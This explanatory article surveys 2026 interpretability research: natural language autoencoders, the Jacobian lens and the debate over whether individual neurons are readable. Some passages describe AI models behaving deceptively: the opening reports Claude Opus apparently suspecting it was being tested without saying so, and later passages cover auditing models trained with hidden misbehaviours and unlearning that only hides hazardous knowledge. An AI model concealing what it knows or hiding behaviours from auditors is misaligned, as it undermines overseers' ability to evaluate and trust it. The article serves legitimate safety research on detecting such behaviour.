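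Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to look for cases in which Opus suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody can check such a suspicion directly, but there is indirect evidence. The descriptions mentioned tests more often for evaluation transcripts than for transcripts of real use, and less often after the researchers made the scenarios more realistic.

They repeated Anthropic's auditing game with AI agents as the investigators. Agents given the descriptions found the root cause of the model's hidden misbehaviour more effectively than agents without them, and could succeed without the training data. This answers the objection that the successful teams in the original game could search that data.

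The descriptions can get details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. An auditor can use the descriptions to form hypotheses, but needs another method to confirm them.

Anthropic released training code, along with trained autoencoders for open models. According to a commenter in Hacker News' *Natural Language Autoencoders* thread, the models were Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Chalnev, an independent researcher, came up with a closely related method at about the same time. Anthropic's contribution was largely to develop the method at frontier scale and test it in audits.

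### The Jacobian lens

Every language model ends with a matrix U that turns its last activation into a score for each possible next token. The *logit lens*, an older technique, applies U to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing. The *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, first corrects for those layers:

scores = U · J · h

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which here describes how a small change in the activation would change the model's final state. J is the average of these matrices over many token positions. The lens produces a list of words that the activation inclines the model towards, including words it never writes. Anthropic introduced the lens in a study of Claude and reported an internal "workspace" of thoughts that don't appear in the output.

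Some positions give very noisy derivatives, which spoil the average. In October, Anthropic described an improved version from its fellowship programme, the *J++ lens*. It groups the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate average for each cluster and learns how to weight these averages. In practice, this mostly means discarding the bad clusters. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens was more reliable than the original at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The researchers released their code and lenses, with a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model.

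The lens also has a fixed vocabulary, since it can only name concepts that correspond to tokens. But it takes very little to build. The table compares the methods for one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations have 8,192 dimensions. It assumes that the natural language autoencoder reads a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

| Method | Weights to compute or train |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 67 million |
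| Sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features (Goodfire's) | 1.1 billion |
| Natural language autoencoder | about 117 billion |
| Sparse autoencoder with 34 million features (the largest Sonnet size) | 550 billion |

A natural language autoencoder is also slow to use, because a model as large as the target must write a passage of text for each description. An auditor could describe selected tokens but would struggle to describe every token in a long transcript.

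### The argument that neurons were readable all along

All these methods assume that raw activations are unreadable. That assumption still seems right for the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special meaning, but in 2026 several groups argued that it is wrong for MLP neurons.

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. They built a circuit-tracing method that works directly on neurons, so it doesn't require training a transcoder. Arora and Wu had also led AxBench, the steering comparison in which sparse autoencoder features did poorly.

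The broadest challenge came from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, the company that had published autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that researchers later used to introduce superposition. A feature for cars appeared to spread into several neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah interpreted this as the network storing the car in a combination of unrelated neurons for later layers to recover. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata wrote that nothing in the network reads that combination, and that, to Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of that kind.

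Cammarata calls the alternative *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one job and gradually gains related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who sees only the end result would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step was a natural extension of the one before.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of *neuron poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The results were similar in much larger models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

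### Older architectures and weaker tools

If neurons are this readable, the earlier researchers must have missed something. Cammarata blames both the networks they studied and the tools they used.

The evidence about architecture comes from InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, adding later improvements that help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things.

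The comparison is well controlled, but it uses an image classifier with about a thousand categories. A language model has to distinguish far more concepts, so superposition is more useful to it.

For language models, the tools matter more. Older neurons typically had one input direction and were either on or off. Most current open models use gated neurons, whose value is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

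SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The gate g therefore determines whether the neuron is active, and u determines the sign of its activation a. The neuron adds a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so it adds w at its positive pole and subtracts it at its negative pole. A tool that mixes the two poles makes one neuron look like a mixture of two.

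Earlier tools also focused on the text that activates a neuron. One tool that Cammarata's team used analyzed only the words before the activation, so it identified unrelated functions for a neuron about the Titanic. In many of these cases, the next word was "boat".

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to the output by using the Jacobian lens to read each neuron's output vector. One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B is active on both a prompt about a password-cracking tool and a prompt about the fourth Gospel. It promotes "John" in these otherwise unrelated prompts, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description based on the neuron's activating text did not mention John.

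Paulo and colleagues had scored neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by the text that activated them and found that they did no better than the features of an untrained autoencoder. Both studies used the same model architecture, so at least some of the difference must come from the tools.

Shone and Dunlap also tested three standard objections to neurons. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output usually kept roughly the same meaning when moved to another layer. Making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so the fact was still readable.

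Better tools don't explain every earlier finding that neurons were hard to interpret. The rater in the one-layer study by Bricken and colleagues also considered the tokens a neuron promoted, and still could not interpret the typical neuron. In a model that small, training can favour neurons that respond to unrelated contexts even without superposition.

### Testing neuron descriptions on Qwen3.6

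Cammarata's percentages rest largely on judgement. In November, Cammarata and four Goodfire colleagues ran more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations.

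They then traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later neurons used it, and grouped activations with similar connections into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

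- A model that saw only the description predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy.
- Replacing the neuron's strong activations with simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.
- Text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The first test involved distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text, which is easier than distinguishing them from similar passages. The simulation is stronger evidence because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

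### A reply: larger models use more neurons per token

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. It measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, must keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which use all their weights on every token, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew, but the number rose.

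| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also questioned Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of active neurons. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. When its neurons are counted, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12%.

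Another criticism applies to mixture-of-experts models in general. A *router* sends each token to a few experts, so an expert's neurons receive only tokens that the router has already sorted. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens instead, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. It also planned to test Cammarata's 90% claim with a labelling study.

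### What features still add

The strongest argument for features is that there are fewer of them to read. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons per token is about 4,600 per layer. The Sonnet dictionaries used fewer than 300 features per token at one layer. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, it is easier to learn what the model is representing from 300 descriptions than from 4,600. But features reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly, and in OpenAI's test this error made GPT-4's predictions much worse.

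The gap between neurons and features is smaller for a single question, because most of the neurons active on a token have nothing to do with the answer, and Arora and colleagues found neurons as sparse as features. The gap matters more to an auditor who doesn't yet know which question to ask, and Google DeepMind recommends sparse autoencoders for that case.

A concept can also be spread over neurons that are each readable. The Arabic feature in the one-layer transformer was spread out like this, and most of the features sampled from Sonnet had no close match among single neurons. Neurons also leave out what attention adds to the residual stream. Google DeepMind noted that larger dictionaries pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, which suggests that the error contains real concepts, not just interference.

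A readable neuron can be a poor detector. The "John" neuron makes sense as part of the model's output, but using it to find discussions of the Bible would also flag text about password crackers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than trained classifiers. Their output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did. Sparse autoencoder features had a similar record as detectors, but using neurons doesn't require training a dictionary.

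Neurons are also more stable than features. Two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn largely different features, whereas everyone who downloads a model gets the same neurons. Shone and Dunlap could therefore compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into the model. They also applied it to models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

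### Open models and an inherited assumption

The 2026 neuron studies, including the two from Anthropic, used models that anyone can download. The natural language autoencoder and the Jacobian lens came from work on Claude, but Anthropic soon released versions for open models. Shone and Dunlap used the lens on Llama.

Outsiders can now afford this work. The figures inneratom-ai reported for Gemma 3 27B imply about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles. At the prices of the feature pipelines, describing all of them would cost between about $500 and $63,000, depending on the model and the amount of checking. The work doesn't require training a dictionary or storing petabytes of activations.

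The work on Sonnet and GPT-4 could have raised the question about neurons earlier. Both teams kept the assumption from toy models that researchers must untangle a network before they can read it. Templeton and colleagues compared features with neurons but scored both with automated interpretability, which relies on the text that activates them. Shone and Dunlap's argument implies that this test would underrate neurons whose meaning lies in what they add to the output. A bigger dictionary or a more capable model would not have exposed the problem, but an outsider with Llama 3.1 8B could have found it in 2024.
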